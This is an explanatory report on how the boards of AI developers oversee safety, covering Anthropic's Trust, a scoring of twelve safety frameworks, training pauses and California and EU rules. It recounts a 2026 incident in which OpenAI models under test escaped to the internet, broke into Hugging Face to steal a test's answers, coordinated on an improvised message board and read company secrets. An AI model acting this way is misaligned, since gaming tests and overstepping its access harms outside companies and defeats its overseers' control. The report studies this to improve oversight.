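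The Trust chooses most of the directors who oversee model releases but has no vote on the releases. When Anthropic announced the structure, it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. If directors approved a model that the trustees considered reckless, the trustees could replace them, but the model might already be on sale. A large enough majority of the other shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this as a safeguard for an experimental design but did not say in the announcement how large the majority must be.

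Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, staff write one report on what a new model can do and another on the safeguards against its misuse. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to release the model. Stelling and colleagues report that the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust receive both reports, and that the Trust also receives the decision and any internal or outside feedback before the release. Employees can report breaches of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic promised a way to bring complaints about that officer to the directors.

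OpenAI's safety committee has explicit power to stop a release, while Anthropic's policy relies on its board's ordinary power to overrule the chief executive. Directors rarely use that power against a chief executive they want to keep. Dismissing one is also hard. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back as chief executive within days.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

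The other large American developers disclose much less. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and driverless cars. DeepMind's safety framework refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", without naming them.

If a model's safeguards fail, Meta promises to stop developing it only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could continue once a competitor's model was equally dangerous. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, which makes him hard for directors to overrule. xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in an emergency, and its framework describes no formal reporting of risk to senior management or the board.

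### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

Much of this detail comes from a scoring exercise by Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI, a research organisation. They compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with practice in industries such as aviation, banking and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored the fourth, on a scale from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two more researchers then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

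Anthropic came first overall with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting their competitors' commitments.

OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90% on whether a board committee oversees risk, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. The table compares five developers on this and other governance criteria.

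| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk committee of the board | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Governance as a whole | 35% | 49% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

Anthropic's score of 25% probably understates its oversight, because the Trust counts under a separate criterion. OpenAI's score of 90% rests on a few lines that give the committee "visibility into processes" and let it review and reverse decisions. Those lines don't specify how soon the committee must hear of an incident or who helps it understand a technical report, so the score probably overstates OpenAI's oversight.

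A score for a company's framework does not measure whether the company follows it. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's tests and limits), although its framework had promised to share those results. A company with careful staff but a short framework will also score too low. Meta scored 21% here but 5% from AI Lab Watch, a separate rating that also counts published research and model cards. Google DeepMind scored 20% on both.

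Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment existed, so a company could score well even if it had set its danger threshold far too high. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can dispute individual scores. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. These low scores matter whatever the companies do in private, because directors without an agreed limit are more likely to underestimate a risk that grows slowly.

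### OpenAI's models and the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had one of the two best scores for board oversight when two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, attacked another company in July 2026. Staff were running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, with the usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, inferred that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to get them.

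This timeline combines dates from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Not For Private Gain:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | An OpenAI team sees agents on separate tasks using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
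| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, which staff repair |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| Mid-July | About 700 agents take part in the attack, with more than 17,000 actions over a weekend |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 19 July | Agents break into OpenAI's own systems and go on to read 956 stored secrets |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models attacked Hugging Face |

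OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some of the early signs. It also found that its training may have encouraged the behaviour, because models sometimes earned rewards after exploiting a flaw to complete a task. Not For Private Gain, citing Reuters, says OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only because Hugging Face had gone public. OpenAI disputes part of this, saying its own security team discovered the unusual activity. Both accounts may be right if the team noticed the activity but didn't know where it led.

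After the attack, OpenAI said that the Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review and receiving regular briefings on the new controls. No public information shows what the committee knew earlier or whether the warnings of May and June reached a director. So although the incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's staff underestimated the risk and trusted their test environment too much, it is not evidence about the directors' own estimates.

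It also shows a weakness in the power to stop releases. The prototype was the main cause of the attack, but OpenAI never intended to release it, so the committee had no release to stop. The committee's oversight formally covers how OpenAI develops models, but someone has to bring the issue to the committee. The most important decision was probably the one on-call staff made on 27 June.

A capability trigger might have helped. If one had automatically stopped the test after any unauthorised internet access by an agent, and required staff to tell the committee's chair within a day, the chair would have heard in May, about two months before the attack.

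OpenAI has also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its work to other groups. The *OpenAI Report Card* dates this to just before the incident, while the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) places it afterwards. Who now prepares the committee's reports matters more to the committee than when the team was dissolved.

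### The training pauses

In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Developers had often discussed such pauses but rarely made them. The company would not say when the two weeks had begun, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August.

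OpenAI paused a second time, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI began a wider review of its models' activity and warned that it might have to "hit pause" again, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*. Sam Altman promised to be as transparent as possible, except about flaws that OpenAI's agents had found in other companies' systems. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

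The pauses slowed OpenAI in a race with its competitors, so they are good evidence that the company took the danger seriously once it saw it. They are weak evidence about the board, because outsiders don't appear to know whether the committee ordered the pauses, approved them or only heard about them.

OpenAI's directors could have acted earlier on the company's outdated Preparedness Framework without any technical knowledge. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year and to add safeguards for "critical" capabilities before any model reached that level. By September 2026 the document was 17 months old. OpenAI may have reviewed it without changing it, but it still described a corporate structure that no longer existed. OpenAI had also by then classed its Astra model as critical in cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain argues that the company was improvising safeguards it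 should already have written down. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework.

More may come out. California's attorney general, who signed the 2025 agreement, is investigating the incident, and Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena.

### Anthropic's pause commitments

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests.

Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Stelling and colleagues scored this promise at 50%, the joint highest mark for a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. The scores don't reflect this version.

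Anthropic explained the change by arguing that if only the careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, since a pause by one of several competitors may delay a danger very little. The previous version had already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had gone ahead without them. But every developer can make the same argument, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry.

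The previous policy required the board to approve changes and gave the Trust a right to be consulted. The directors therefore presumably approved this change, two months before the Trust's appointees became a majority. Their votes, the trustees' advice and any objections are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board weighed the loss of the commitment carefully or accepted management's case.

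### METR's finding on the pace of research

The estimate concerned how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters to a board because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less time to prepare safeguards for each new model.

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR found that the company had understated the acceleration.

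If capability used to double every four months and now doubles every two, a three-month-old estimate is too low by a factor of 2.8 instead of 1.7.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help others speed up their own research. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic amended the filing for its planned stock market listing to say that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The amendment only partly answers METR's criticism, which was about the company's account of what was already happening.

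METR's finding concerns a published report, and the directors may have had better figures. It isn't public whether they questioned the August report or read METR's evidence without the redactions. Their names are on the filing, though, and US law requires a majority of a company's directors to sign such a filing. Once it takes effect, they can be liable for serious misstatements in it unless they investigated with reasonable care. Unlike a Caremark claim, such a case doesn't require proof of bad faith. Selling shares to the public may therefore give Anthropic's directors a stronger legal reason to get this estimate right than the duty of oversight does.

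### What California and the EU require of boards

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally. The law does not require the board to approve a release or have a safety committee.

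The law's most direct requirement is that a developer give staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and pass their reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This helps when executives would rather keep a warning quiet, but quarterly reporting is slow. If an OpenAI employee had filed a report in mid-May, the company could lawfully have waited until mid-August, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, to pass it to the directors.

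The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. In February, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be especially embarrassing because the law requires companies to do little more than adopt a voluntary plan and be honest about it. OpenAI said it was complying with the law.

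Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though Meta refused to in 2025. A signatory must make its board or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing the most serious risks, and the simplest way to comply is to name a committee. One group of executives manages the risks, and at least one other executive, who must not also run research or product development, monitors them. Someone else, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that this system works.

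That division of work addresses the dependence on management more directly than anything in SB 53. The last part would probably be the biggest change for OpenAI, since its framework scored 0% on internal audit. But the Code includes no test of whether the directors on the committee understand what they read.

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, because the newer document largely covers models released to the public and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input on its tests. OpenAI says the two documents overlap and that it will keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework. If the critics are right, the promises OpenAI can be fined for breaking are weaker than its voluntary ones.

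### Evaluators who report to directors

Independent evaluators could give directors a source of evidence other than management, but their usefulness depends largely on who hires them. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and they published 91 pages on it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the message board in May and the alert of 27 June. OpenAI disclosed both in its own report, but the outside investigation didn't cover why staff had let the test continue.

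If the safety committee had hired the investigators, the directors could have chosen the dates. Direct reporting to the board would also let directors see confidential evidence. Anthropic may have had good reason to keep METR's evidence from competitors, but that reason doesn't apply to its own board.

Accounting offers a precedent. Since 2002, the audit committee of a US-listed company, not its management, has had to appoint, pay and oversee the outside auditor. Auditors still miss frauds, partly because they want to keep the client. AI evaluators would have the same incentive and a more basic difficulty, since they can test only the models that the developer lets them use. None of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study promised not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures.

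Executives could object that few people can do this work, that it would slow releases, and that each extra person with access might leak something. Lawyers might add that directors would find it hard to claim they never understood a written warning sent straight to them. That would expose them to more lawsuits, but it would also give them a strong reason to act. On balance, the case for direct reporting seems good, at least for a developer's most capable models, though nobody appears to have tried it as a permanent arrangement.

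Directors would also have to know what to ask for. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over a developer's research and whether people can still supervise it. The measures include how often AI systems try to subvert their instructions, what permissions those systems have, and how researchers spend their time. The paper's central idea is the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves.

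Suppose staff at a developer review 2,000 of the 4,000 changes made to its code each week. A year later, AI agents make most of the changes, and there are 20,000 a week. Better tools let staff review 6,000 of them. Management could truthfully tell the board that reviews had tripled, but the share reviewed would have fallen from 50% to 30%, and the number of unreviewed changes would have risen from 2,000 to 14,000. An evaluator working for the directors could sample those 14,000 and check whether any had loosened the limits on a test environment.
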